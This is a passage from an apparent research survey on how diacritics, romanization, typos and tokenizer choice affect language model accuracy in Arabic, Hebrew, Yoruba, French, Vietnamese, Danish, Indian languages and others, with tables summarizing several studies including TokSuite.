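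A tokenizer can avoid the problem without new letters. *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding* proposes a pattern that keeps every mark with its letter, so "dọ́gba" stays in one piece. The pattern also leaves the stored text unchanged, whereas the original encoding usually cannot be restored after normalization.

There is little evidence on how much normalization changes token counts. *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025) compares tokenizers trained for 17 languages with and without rules that standardize their scripts. The rules changed up to 6% of the distinct words and lowered fertility slightly but consistently. *The African Language Tax* (2026) warns that mixed encodings could double the token count in scripts with many marks, and therefore converts all text to NFC before counting. The 14 tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared differ in whether and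 how they normalize text.

### Normalizing marks or removing them

Some developers remove the marks. Their program converts the text to NFD or NFKD and deletes every character that Unicode classes as a "nonspacing mark". This turns "é" into "e", but it does more damage in Hindi. In "नमस्ते" (namaste), it deletes both diacritics and leaves "नमसत", which is no longer the same word.

Gorman and Pinter argue, in an opinion piece supported by case studies, that developers should normalize text consistently and in most cases keep the marks. To test normalization, they trained a parser on the Hindi collection with the two encodings of "flood". A parser works out the grammar of a sentence, for example that "dog" is the subject of "barks" in "the dog barks". Its score is the percentage of words that it links to the right word with the right relation. The parser scored 87.09 with the original text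 and 87.38 after they converted the training and test sentences to NFKC.

The gain of 0.29 points removed about 2% of the errors (0.29 ÷ 12.91) with almost no effort. It is still weak evidence about language models, because the parser is a much smaller kind of program. Gorman and Pinter also report only one score for each version, so part of the gain could be chance variation between training runs. Every normalization form stores a Hindi letter and its dot as two code points, because the Unicode Consortium excludes such letters from the joining step. Gorman and Pinter write that NFKC joins them, but this mistake doesn't affect the experiment, which tested whether one consistent encoding helps.

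Gorman and Pinter's evidence against removing marks is more varied. GreekBERT, a language model for Greek, was trained on text without accents and does poorly at analysing the forms of Greek words. The missing accents may be the reason, though the comparison does not isolate their effect. In a translation program, adding an optional stress mark to a Russian verb meaning "fall" changed the translation to "grow", while a related verb was translated correctly only with the mark. However, a medical model explained Romanian terms better without marks, which Gorman and Pinter link to how people usually type Romanian.

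Keeping optional marks can more than double the number of tokens in a sentence. With the tokenizer of Meta's first LLaMA model, a Spanish sentence took 63 tokens with its accents and 62 without. An Arabic sentence took 62 tokens with its marks and 28 without, and a Hebrew sentence took 98 with and 42 without. These are single examples, but the Arabic and Hebrew differences are large enough to make marked text a useful test of whether extra tokens harm accuracy.

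### Fully marked Arabic

Inoue and colleagues ran this test on nine models. Five were built mainly for Arabic: AceGPT-v2, ALLaM, Fanar, Jais and Jais 2. Aya-Expanse, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 are open multilingual models, and GPT-4o was the only commercial model. The open models had between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from three tests. ArabicMMLU has 14,455 questions from school exams, ArabCulture has 3,482 about everyday life in Arab countries, and AraTrust has 522 about trustworthiness. The researchers prepared three versions of each:

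- No marks: a program deleted them all.
- Natural marks: the text stayed as its writers had left it, with marks on 19.0% of the words in ArabicMMLU and fewer than 2% in the other two.
- Full marks: another program added marks to almost every word, about as many as in a children's book.

The instructions stayed in English. The next table shows accuracy averaged over the nine models.

| | No marks | Natural marks | Full marks |
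|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 63.1% | 63.1% | 54.7% |
| ArabCulture | 43.3% | 43.4% | 41.8% |
| AraTrust | 81.9% | 81.9% | 72.0% |
| Average of the three tests | 62.7% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Natural marks made almost no difference, even on the questions that contained them, where the average was 67.0% without the marks and 67.4% with them. Only about one question in six contained any, so most questions were identical in the first two versions.

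Full vowel marks lowered the average score by 6.6 points, and 23 of the 27 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss. On ArabicMMLU, Llama-3.1 fell from 56.4% to 42.5%, while GPT-4o fell from 80.8% to 79.4%. The small average loss on ArabCulture is weak evidence of robustness, because six of the eight open models scored 35% to 37% there with natural marks, which is probably close to guessing.

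Some of the loss may come from wrong marks. The program that added them marks only 88.9% of words correctly, so if errors are independent, a 20-word question has only about a 10% chance of containing none (0.889²⁰). An error in a grammatical ending may be harmless, but a wrong vowel can turn "writer" into "he corresponded". GPT-4o lost very little on the same text, so the errors did not make many questions unanswerable, but they may have affected weaker models more.

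The results also complicate the advice to keep marks. Someone using one of these open models on a fully marked children's story would probably benefit from deleting the marks first, since the average score was 6.5 points higher without them. This is consistent with Gorman and Pinter's advice, which is for developers, because models cannot learn marks that are missing from their training text. Deleting marks would also be a mistake where they carry information that the rest of the sentence does not. The original exam questions had few marks, so readers evidently did not need full marking to understand them.

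English has no comparable set of optional vowel marks, so these losses are not strictly a robustness gap. They do reflect variation that Arabic readers encounter in ordinary books.

### More tokens without more damage

Inoue and colleagues also counted tokens per word in a separate collection of Arabic text. The table lists these counts beside the losses to show whether the models with the most tokens per word lost the most. The last column gives the drop from natural to full marks, averaged over the three tests.

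| | Tokens per word, no marks | Tokens per word, full marks | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 1.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 points |
| AceGPT-v2 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 points |
| Llama-3.1 | 2.6 | 5.8 | 12.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.3 | 0.7 points |
| Fanar | 2.4 | 6.7 | 6.6 points |
| Aya-Expanse | 2.2 | 7.8 | 6.6 points |
| Qwen3 | 2.4 | 7.8 | 3.0 points |
| Jais | 1.9 | 9.3 | 12.5 points |
| Jais 2 | 1.9 | 10.1 | 6.0 points |

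Models that use more tokens per word did not consistently lose more accuracy. Jais 2 uses 10.1 tokens per word, the most of any model, yet it lost only half as much accuracy as Llama, which uses 5.8. Across all nine models, the correlation between the last two columns is about 0.18, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. With only nine models, a correlation that low could easily be chance.

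Comparing Jais with Jais 2 seems to weaken the fragmentation explanation. Jais's vocabulary lacks entries for some marks, so a single mark can take several byte tokens, and Inoue and colleagues attribute its large loss to this. But Jais 2 splits marked words even more finely and lost less than half as much.

AceGPT-v2 and Llama-3.1 are the most useful pair to compare because their tokenizers match on every measurement, including vocabulary size and the number of entries with marks, so they almost certainly split text the same way. Llama still lost 4.9 points more than AceGPT. AceGPT's focus on Arabic may have helped, though the models differ in other ways too. Most of the difference comes from AraTrust, the smallest test, where Llama lost 21.4 points and AceGPT lost 10.4. On the much larger ArabicMMLU, Llama lost 13.9 points and AceGPT lost 10.9.

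Fragmentation may still hurt performance within each model. Fully marking the Arabic text raised the number of tokens and lowered the average score for all nine models, but it also made the words less familiar and introduced errors, and this experiment cannot separate the effects of these three changes. It does show that the number of tokens per word is a poor predictor of which model will perform best on marked Arabic.

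Inoue and colleagues compared the models' internal vectors for the same word with and without marks, and found that they became almost identical in the middle layers. But vectors for unrelated words also grow more alike in those layers, so the similarity is weak evidence that the models recovered the same word from different tokens.

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) also reports that token counts do not fully explain why models do worse in Arabic. Its medical questions took about 2.4 tokens per word in Arabic and 1.5 to 1.6 in English. But some models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, held up better than others as the Arabic questions became longer and more complex.

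### Arabic and Hebrew word pairs

Marks can also affect the same model very differently in different tasks. In *When Similar Means Different*, Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) tested models on 1,858 pairs of similar Arabic and Hebrew words. Some are cognates, which share an origin and, in this test, a meaning. Others are false friends, such as Arabic laḥm, "meat", and Hebrew leḥem, "bread". The rest are loanwords that both languages borrowed from elsewhere, such as "sushi".

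In the first task, the model was given a pair of words and had to classify them as cognates, loanwords or false friends. In the second, it was given an Arabic sentence and a Hebrew sentence and had to decide whether only the Arabic one made sense, only the Hebrew one, or both. Both sentences made sense for cognates and loanwords. For false friends, an annotator had translated a sentence and put the misleading word into the translation. For example, a Hebrew sentence about a baker selling bread would become an Arabic one about a baker selling meat.

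The researchers ran both tasks with and without vowel marks, which programs had added automatically in both languages. These are some of the accuracies:

| | Word pairs: no marks | Word pairs: marks | Sentences: no marks | Sentences: marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 82.1% | 79.4% | 79.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.5% | 77.8% | 79.6% | 36.5% |
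| GPT-4o | 73.9% | 75.6% | 74.8% | 44.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9% | 69.8% | 57.2% | 55.2% |

Marks lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.8 points on word pairs but by 45.9 points on sentences, to about the level of random guessing among three answers. GPT-4o, which had barely lost accuracy on fully marked Arabic exams, lost 29.9 points on the sentences. Fragmentation alone is unlikely to explain the difference between word pairs and sentences, because the same tokenizer handles marked words in both tasks, though sentences contain more of them.

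The design of the sentence task partly explains the pattern. "Both" is the right answer to 1,494 of the 2,222 questions, so a model that always chose it would score 67%. Even without marks, Llama-3.3-70B answered correctly for only 8.1% of the false friends, and it got most of its points from questions where both sentences were fine. Its small loss therefore does not show better understanding.

Gemma's score collapsed once the text had marks because it tended to choose the Hebrew sentence alone. This raised its correct answers from 223 to 315 on the 364 questions where only the Hebrew sentence made sense, but it made many more mistakes on the other questions. The marks seem to have biased Gemma towards Hebrew rather than made the words unreadable.

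Errors in the Arabic marks could produce such a preference, since a wrongly marked word may make a sentence odd. If the marking was as accurate as in the study by Inoue and colleagues, only about one Arabic sentence in five would be free of errors. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and another of their results suggests it is incomplete. When they converted the sentences to Latin letters instead, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell even further, by 54.7 points, and Gemma tended to choose the Arabic sentence.

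## Text typed without accents or in Latin letters

Fully marked Arabic is hard for many models because it shows vowel marks that writers normally omit. Other languages have the reverse problem, because people leave out diacritics that the standard spelling requires. Many speakers of Hindi, Telugu and other Indian languages type in Latin letters, which researchers call romanization.

### Why people type this way

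Keyboards and software are a large part of the reason people type without diacritics. Most electronic Yoruba text has none. *Attentive Sequence-to-Sequence Learning for Diacritic Restoration of Yorùbá Language Text* (Orife, 2018) attributes this to poor support in devices and programs. *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Typographical Noise in Yorùbá QA* (Okewunmi, James and Fajemila, 2025) also mentions keyboards, along with habit. Even when a keyboard offers marked letters, each one usually takes an extra keystroke or a long press, so it is faster to leave the marks off.

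Informal writing also has its own conventions. French writers may turn "j'ai" (I have) into "jai", and Vietnamese "teencode" shortens "không" (not) to "ko". Some professional writers omit diacritics too. Adelani, Ruiter and colleagues (2021) note in *The Effect of Domain and Diacritics in Yorùbá-English Neural Machine Translation* that online news in Yoruba often lacks them, including articles from the BBC.

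Typos usually affect only some words, but someone typing Yoruba on an English keyboard may leave the diacritics off every word. Different words may then be spelled the same, which loses information, and familiar words may turn into spellings the model has rarely seen.

### One spelling for several words

The Yoruba form "igba" shows how information disappears. Gali and Muhammad (2026), in *Yo-ByT5*, list four words that share this spelling once the tone marks are gone:

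| With marks | Tones | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| igbá | mid, high | calabash |
| ìgbà | low, low | time, period |
| ìgbá | low, high | garden egg (a small aubergine) |
| igba | mid, mid | two hundred |

The mid tone normally has no mark, so "igba", meaning "two hundred", is spelled the same with or without tone marks. A reader who sees "igba" on its own cannot tell whether the writer meant that number or left the marks off another word.

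Orife measured the ambiguity in a corpus of about a million words. Marks appeared on 85% of the words, and 32% of the distinct unmarked forms corresponded to two or more marked words. About 92% of the corpus came from an online Bible, so everyday writing may give different figures. The 32% counts each form once, however often people use it. The share of ambiguous words in an ordinary sentence is probably higher, because 64% of one-syllable forms were ambiguous and short words tend to be common.

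Another measure is the average number of marked words for each unmarked form:

ambiguity = distinct marked words ÷ distinct unmarked forms

"Igba" alone would score 4, and a language whose marks never distinguish words would score 1. The next table gives values from an earlier comparison that Orife cites, along with the share of words that carry marks.

| | Words with marks | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
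| Yoruba | 85% | 1.26 |
| Vietnamese | over 90% | 1.21 |
| Romanian | about 40% | 1.05 |
| French | about 20% | 1.04 |

Orife's own corpus gave 1.47 for Yoruba, so the value depends on the text. Still, removing accents loses much less information in French than in Yoruba or Vietnamese.

The rest of the sentence can often make up for the missing marks. Adelani and colleagues trained programs to translate Yoruba into English, once from marked text and once from unmarked text. They measured how closely the output matched a human translation using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100. One type of program scored 14.0 with and without the marks, and another scored 16.3 with and without them. These scores are low, and a weak translation program may make little use of the marks, but the result suggests that the surrounding words usually show which "igba" the writer meant.

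### Rare spellings

Leaving off diacritics can also hurt a model's performance when no word becomes ambiguous. The French word "école" (school) appears many times in training data. A French reader recognises "ecole" at once, but the model receives it as different tokens, which probably stood for this word less often in training.

Danish allows a fairly clean test of this effect. People without a Danish keyboard can write its three extra letters, æ, ø and å, as ae, oe and aa. This keeps nearly all the information, since "oe" still differs from a plain "o". Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs for Low-Resource Offensive Language*, made these replacements in 3,289 Facebook and Reddit comments and asked four open models which were offensive.

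They scored the models with F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are offensive, and recall is the share of offensive comments that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a model flags 20 comments, of which 10 are offensive, and misses another 30 offensive ones, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33.

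The plain spelling generally lowered the scores. When the comments were in their natural proportions, about 13% of them offensive, Gemma's average F1 fell from 0.486 to 0.258, though Qwen did slightly better with the plain spelling. Adl Zarabi and colleagues conclude that the Danish letters carry a meaningful signal. But "ae" and "oe" carry almost the same signal, so the models seem more likely to have just learned the standard spelling better. The size of Gemma's loss is uncertain because the scoring program counted every answer in the wrong format as "not offensive".

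Crimean Tatar, a Turkic language written in both Latin and Cyrillic, provides similar evidence. *TUMLU* (2025), a set of exam questions in Turkic languages, includes the same questions in both scripts, and automatic conversion between them makes hardly any errors. All three models did better in Latin, which is also the more common script. A large collection of web text contains about 21.4 million Crimean Tatar words in Latin and only 1.9 million in Cyrillic. But Latin may also have helped because Crimean Tatar shares its letters with Turkish and hundreds of other languages.

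The spelling without diacritics can be the more common one. If most electronic Yoruba lacks diacritics, "igba" may appear more often than "ìgbà" in training data. Omitting the marks would then remove information but make the text more like the training data, so performance could improve or worsen overall.

### Missing accents in French

The French benchmark that Yu and colleagues published in October 2026 mainly tests unfamiliar spellings, because it leaves out several words that become ambiguous without their accents. It never turns "où" (where) into "ou" (or), for example, or "sûr" (sure) into "sur" (on).

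The benchmark has 4,200 questions from seven kinds of task, including reading comprehension, maths and rating product reviews. For each task, 200 questions have apostrophes removed, 200 have accents removed and 200 have typos from neighbouring keys on a French keyboard. Each question appears in its original form, in a light version with 5% of the words changed, and in a heavy version that keeps those changes and adds more to reach 10%. Both percentages are half as high for apostrophes.

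Yu and colleagues tested their six models on 3,360 of the questions and kept the rest for another experiment. The overall loss of 0.6 to 1.8 points in the heavy versions combines all three kinds of change. The next table shows the drop in accuracy for each kind, in points, averaged over the seven tasks. A minus sign means that accuracy rose.

| | Accents, light | Accents, heavy | Apostrophes, heavy | Typos, heavy |
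|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.4 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Typos did the most harm in every model. They affected as many words as the missing accents did, so a wrong letter is worse than a missing accent. Each column covers 1,120 questions per model, so the accent losses in the heavy version amount to 1 to 10 questions. In the light version, three models did slightly better without the accents. Differences this small could easily be chance.

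Someone who types without any accents may see a larger drop than these figures suggest. About a fifth of French words have an accent, so even the heavy version left roughly half of the accented words unchanged. It also kept the accents on ambiguous words such as "où", which a hurried writer would drop.

Accuracy alone hides some of the effect, because a model can become less sure of the right answer and still choose it. Yu and colleagues therefore also recorded the probability that each model gave to every option. They scored these probabilities with the Brier score, where lower is better:

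Brier score = sum over the options of (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives an option, and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. If a question has two options and the model gives the right one 80%, the score is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If that probability falls to 60%, the score rises to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, although the model still favors the right answer.

In the heavy versions, the Brier score rose by 0.010 to 0.018 in all six models, and the average probability of the right answer fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Most of this came from typos. For Qwen3-8B, the Brier score rose by about 0.009 with missing accents and 0.037 with typos. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probabilities were not always less affected. Qwen3-32B lost about half as much accuracy as Qwen3-14B, yet its Brier score rose more.

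More answers also changed than the small drops in accuracy suggest. Gemma-3-4B changed its answer to 11.5% of the questions in the heavy versions, but its accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because some changes went from wrong to right or from one wrong answer to another. In every model, most of the newly wrong answers came from the quarter of questions where the model's top two options had been closest. A few missing accents or typos therefore matter mainly when the model was already nearly undecided.

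### Missing diacritics in Vietnamese

Removing every diacritic does much more damage, at least in Vietnamese. Ha, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?*, tested four models on 13 classification tasks, such as recognising hate speech or the topic of a comment. These specialised models choose from a list of labels and cannot chat. Without any diacritics in the text, their average F1 fell by 9.5 to 15.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

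Teencode and typos did less harm, but they also changed much less of the text. The table gives the results for JEV, the strongest of the four. The last column is the drop divided by the percentage of characters changed.

| | Characters changed | Average F1 | Drop | Drop per 1% of characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 69.4 | | |
| Teencode | 2.1% | 68.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Typos | 4.9% | 66.4 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
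| No diacritics | 18.3% | 59.9 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Removing diacritics did no more harm per changed character than typos did, but it did more harm overall because it changed many more characters. This calculation assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of changes, which may not hold at high rates, but it shows why a test that removes only a few accents can show little harm.

Part of the loss probably comes from ambiguity. Orife cites research in which about 80% of marked Vietnamese words became ambiguous without their marks. Rare spellings may also contribute, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Ha and colleagues did not test English, where removing diacritics would change almost nothing.

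### Typing errors in Yoruba

Okewunmi and colleagues compared Yoruba with English, but they tested typing errors instead of missing diacritics. Their 50 questions cover Yoruba culture and general knowledge and average about 15 words each.

A program then made 48 faulty versions of each question by changing between 10% and 40% of the characters. The errors were inserted letters, swapped letters, letters replaced by those on neighbouring keys, or a mix of several kinds. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash each responded to all 2,400 versions. Gemini also rated each response from 1 to 5 for how well it showed an understanding of the question. The table gives the average ratings, with the share of refusals and requests for clarification in brackets.

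| Characters changed | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 (0.7%) | 4.9 (1.0%) | 4.8 (0.4%) |
| 20% | 4.3 (8.4%) | 4.5 (8.0%) | 4.2 (2.5%) |
| 30% | 3.2 (29.4%) | 3.4 (19.7%) | 3.1 (13.4%) |
| 40% | 2.3 (59.1%) | 2.1 (35.0%) | 2.2 (38.1%) |

Comprehension and accuracy stayed high on English translations of the same questions with the same kinds of error. This is a robustness gap in commercial models, but the models are from an older generation, and the paper shows the English results only for Gemini.

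The gap is clearest at error rates that few people reach. The models still understood nearly everything with 10% of characters wrong, a rate at which about 41% of five-letter words contain an error. With 40% of characters wrong, that share rises to 92%. The study is small, and one of the models tested also served as the judge. Okewunmi and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger amount of English training text, including text with errors, but they did not test this explanation.

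### Health messages in Indian languages

The most realistic evidence on romanization comes from *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which used WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and caregivers had sent to an Indian nonprofit's health service. The sample was 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages, drawn from about 133,000 conversations. Eight models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency or too unclear to judge.

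Romanized messages made up 56% of the sample. Khullar and colleagues reported shares of 83% for Hindi and 73% for Telugu, though their Hindi count (702 of 860) gives 82%. Marathi had the lowest share, at 39%. The researchers chose the sample to cover every language, so the overall 56% may differ from the share in the service's normal traffic.

Every model did worst on romanized messages, with an average drop in performance of 8.6% across models and languages. The next table gives two models' F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, with each label weighted by how common it is.

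| | GPT-4o: native script | GPT-4o: romanized | Qwen3-80B: native script | Qwen3-80B: romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 82.6 | 79.9 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Marathi | 68.6 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 55.9 |
| Kannada | 77.8 | 75.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Telugu | 81.5 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 66.6 |
| Punjabi | 86.5 | 78.3 | 85.0 | 73.5 |
| Nepali | 80.7 | 71.8 | 80.1 | 68.3 |
| All messages | 78.5 | 75.9 | 78.2 | 70.5 |

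The last row understates the problem. GPT-4o's overall gap is 2.6 points, but its six language gaps average 5.8. For Qwen3-80B, the figures are 7.7 and 12.1. Hindi, where both models do fairly well, makes up 40% of the romanized messages but only 15% of those in native script, which raises the overall romanized score.

Different people wrote the romanized and native-script messages, so their content could also differ. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a medical test, and had GPT-4o translate each one into both scripts. Five models still scored an average of 5.4 points lower on the romanized versions. They also had GPT-4o convert the real romanized messages into native script, which raised Qwen3-80B's score from 70.5 to 78.0. Both results suggest that the spelling causes most of the gap.

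The kinds of error matter as much as their number. This table shows how the four best models labelled the real messages:

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Unclear | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Not an emergency | Not an emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Not an emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
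| Not an emergency | Unclear | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised emergencies almost as often in romanized messages as in native script, and they less often made the most dangerous error, dismissing an emergency as routine. The largest change was that they called twice as many routine questions unclear. One woman asked in romanized Hindi what to do and avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o recognised her message as a general inquiry but called it too vague, while it correctly labelled a similar question in Marathi script as routine.

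Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this organisation. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached by the 56% share and the 8.6% penalty. The estimate is rough because it treats a drop in F1 score as an equal rise in the error rate and assumes one message per person.

### Understanding the message but choosing the wrong urgency

Khullar and colleagues also report that models often seem to interpret a romanized message correctly but still misclassify its urgency. In one test prompt, a patient has stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. Qwen3-32B classified the Hindi-script version as an emergency. For the romanized version, its reasoning identified the surgery, pain and fever and noted that they could indicate an emergency, but the model chose the middle label, "conditionally emergent".

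To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-5.1 read Qwen3-32B's reasoning for each wrong answer and decide whether Qwen had understood the message. GPT-5.1 agreed with human judges about 86% of the time. The next table gives the share of errors made despite apparent understanding. The last column gives the points Qwen3-32B still lost with the romanized version on HealthBench prompts it understood in both scripts.

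| | Understood, real messages | Understood, HealthBench | Remaining drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.6% | 91.8% | 2.0 |
| Punjabi | 46.6% | 82.0% | −0.8 |
| Marathi | 38.7% | 66.5% | 8.9 |
| Nepali | 34.4% | 61.5% | 4.7 |
| Telugu | 26.1% | 30.9% | 1.0 |
| Kannada | 19.4% | 30.5% | 11.2 |

On the real messages, the finding holds mainly for Hindi. Across all six languages, the model had interpreted the message correctly in only about 45% of its errors, and in Kannada and Telugu it had usually misinterpreted the message.

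Khullar and colleagues attribute the remaining drop, which averages 3.8 points, solely to the script. But they told GPT-5.1 to accept missing details and slight distortions as long as the main meaning survived. A model could pass this check despite missing a detail that affected the urgency, so some of the drop may reflect partial misunderstanding.

Tokenization, the popular explanation for the robustness gap, also does not easily explain the results on romanized text. Qwen's tokenizer splits Kannada script almost into single characters, yet Qwen3-80B scored 22.3 points lower on romanized messages than on messages in Kannada script. Khullar and colleagues did not count tokens, but their results suggest that a model can do better with familiar spelling in a script that takes many tokens than with unfamiliar spelling in Latin letters.

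## Is the tokenizer the cause?

Several of the results so far fit poorly with the idea that fragmentation causes the robustness gap. But most of them come from already released models, which differ in much more than the tokenizer. If Qwen handles typos in Hindi better than Llama does, the cause could be its tokenizer, training text, size, design or length of training. Even models with the same tokenizer can differ widely, as AceGPT and Llama did on fully marked Arabic. To isolate the tokenizer's effect, researchers have to train models that differ only in their tokenizer.

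Altıntaş and colleagues tested this in TokSuite, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their results suggest that the tokenizer affects robustness, but apparently not through the number of tokens it produces.

### Fourteen models alike except for the tokenizer

Each of the 14 models has about one billion parameters, not counting the vectors for its tokens, and follows the design of Meta's Llama 3.2. Most of the tokenizers come from well-known models such as GPT-2, GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and BLOOM. ByT5's tokenizer has no learned vocabulary and treats every byte as a token. TokenMonster's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, all learned from English text.

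Training starts from random numbers, and a different start can change the result. The researchers therefore pooled the 14 vocabularies into one list and gave every token on it a random starting vector. If the vocabularies of GPT-2 and Qwen both contain "house", the models trained with those vocabularies start with the same vector for it. The models' other layers also started out identical.

Every model trained on the same number of tokens:

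100,000 steps × 256 passages × 4,096 tokens ≈ 105 billion tokens

About 40 billion of these tokens were English, and Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish had about 15 billion each. Because tokenizers differ in how much text each token covers, the model with ByT5's tokenizer was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with XGLM's on 477. The researchers accepted this difference because developers usually plan training in tokens, and because models trained on the same text would need different numbers of training steps, which also affects performance.

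Native speakers translated the test's 40 easy English questions into the other four languages. Including the perturbed versions and two smaller sets on maths and science, the benchmark has 4,941 items. But a model that is unsure of one fact may fail many versions of the same question, so these items carry less information than 4,941 separate questions would.

### Which changes did more harm outside English?

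The next table gives the relative drops in accuracy, averaged over the 14 models.

| | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Noise (typos, scanning errors, missing spaces) | 15% | 21% |
| Spelling and grammar errors | 11% | 8% |
| Changes in word form | 24% | 4% |
| Foreign keyboards and romanization | not tested | 31% |
| Optional diacritics | not tested | 44% |

Noise did more harm outside English, but spelling errors, grammar errors and changes in word form did less. These averages hide large differences between languages:

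| | English | Italian | Turkish | Chinese | Farsi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neighbouring keys | 18% | 18% | 24% | 19% | 26% |
| Other typos | 15% | 23% | 17% | | |
| Spelling errors | 14% | 9% | 22% | | |
| Grammar errors | 4% | 0% | 13% | | |
| Contractions | 28% | 4% | | | |
| Inflections | 12% | | 7% | | |

Wrong-key typos are the only type of error here that all five languages share. They did more harm in Turkish and Farsi than in English, and about as much harm in Italian and Chinese as in English. Script does not explain this pattern, since Turkish uses Latin letters and Chinese does not.

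For spelling and grammar errors, the average for "other languages" covers only Turkish and Italian. Models lost more accuracy in Turkish than in English and less in Italian, so the low average of 8% does not show the robustness gap in Turkish.

The large English loss from changes in word form comes mainly from contractions, such as "Google's" for "Google is". Most of the questions are unfinished sentences ending in "is" that the model has to complete. A contraction at that point looks like a possessive, so "The capital of France's" is likely to be continued differently. The loss may therefore be due more to the test's format than to English itself.

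Performance fell most with forms that are rare in ordinary text. Adding the optional vowel marks to Farsi lowered it by 41%. Writing Chinese in Pinyin, its standard romanization, lowered it by 60% without tone marks and 49% with them. The drop was smaller with tone marks, which add bytes but also distinguish words. Wrong accents in Italian, such as "é" for "è", lowered performance by only 10%.

### Do more tokens mean more damage?

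If extra tokens cause the robustness gap, tokenizers with higher premiums should produce larger gaps. The table lists the tokenizers in increasing order of average premium for the four other languages. The last column shows the average relative drop over all kinds of change.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Premium | Noise: English | Noise: other | Gap (points) | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
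| XGLM | 256,008 | 1.18 | 12% | 22% | 10 | 22% |
| Aya | 255,029 | 1.26 | 19% | 25% | 6 | 26% |
| ByT5 | 259 | 1.27 | 14% | 18% | 4 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 1.32 | 16% | 25% | 9 | 26% |
| mBERT | 110,000 | 1.36 | 18% | 22% | 4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 1.43 | 16% | 19% | 3 | 24% |
| Tekken | 130,000 | 1.45 | 14% | 21% | 7 | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 1.46 | 15% | 24% | 9 | 26% |
| BLOOM | 250,680 | 1.59 | 18% | 18% | 0 | 22% |
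| Qwen 3 | 151,646 | 1.73 | 16% | 23% | 7 | 26% |
| Phi-3 | 32,064 | 2.54 | 17% | 21% | 4 | 25% |
| Comma | 64,000 | 2.74 | 11% | 20% | 9 | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 3.44 | 14% | 21% | 7 | 25% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 5.31 | 10% | 18% | 8 | 17% |

The gap correlates only weakly with the premium (about 0.19), and with 14 tokenizers this could easily be chance. XGLM's tokenizer has the lowest premium but the largest gap. Altıntaş and colleagues also report that fertility, vocabulary size and premium do not explain the differences in robustness.

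TokenMonster's tokenizer has the highest premium, yet its model lost the least accuracy overall. The researchers suspect that consistency helps. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space before it, while TokenMonster's treats the two alike. Its model also had the lowest clean accuracy, 76% compared with an average of 84%, so it had less accuracy to lose. But after subtracting the 25% that guessing would earn, it lost about 25% of its remaining score, compared with an average of about 34%. This tokenizer seems to make a model more robust in general, but the gap between English and other languages was still 8 points.

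The model with BLOOM's tokenizer shows no noise gap on average, but its losses vary by language. With wrong keys, it lost 11% in Chinese, 16% in Italian, 23% in Farsi and 34% in Turkish. The tokenizer's premiums for these languages rise in the same order, from 0.93 to 1.98, which is consistent with the popular explanation. By contrast, GPT-2's tokenizer has its highest premium, 5.35, for Farsi, but its model lost only 16% there, the same as in Italian and less than in English.

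Within a single language, more tokens per word may even help. For wrong-key typos in Turkish, the correlation between tokens per word and the relative drop is about −0.58, so models whose tokenizers split words into more tokens tended to lose less. The correlation is only about −0.26 without ByT5 and TokenMonster. The researchers give the same explanation as for Devanagari, that a typo leaves more tokens intact when the word is split into more of them.

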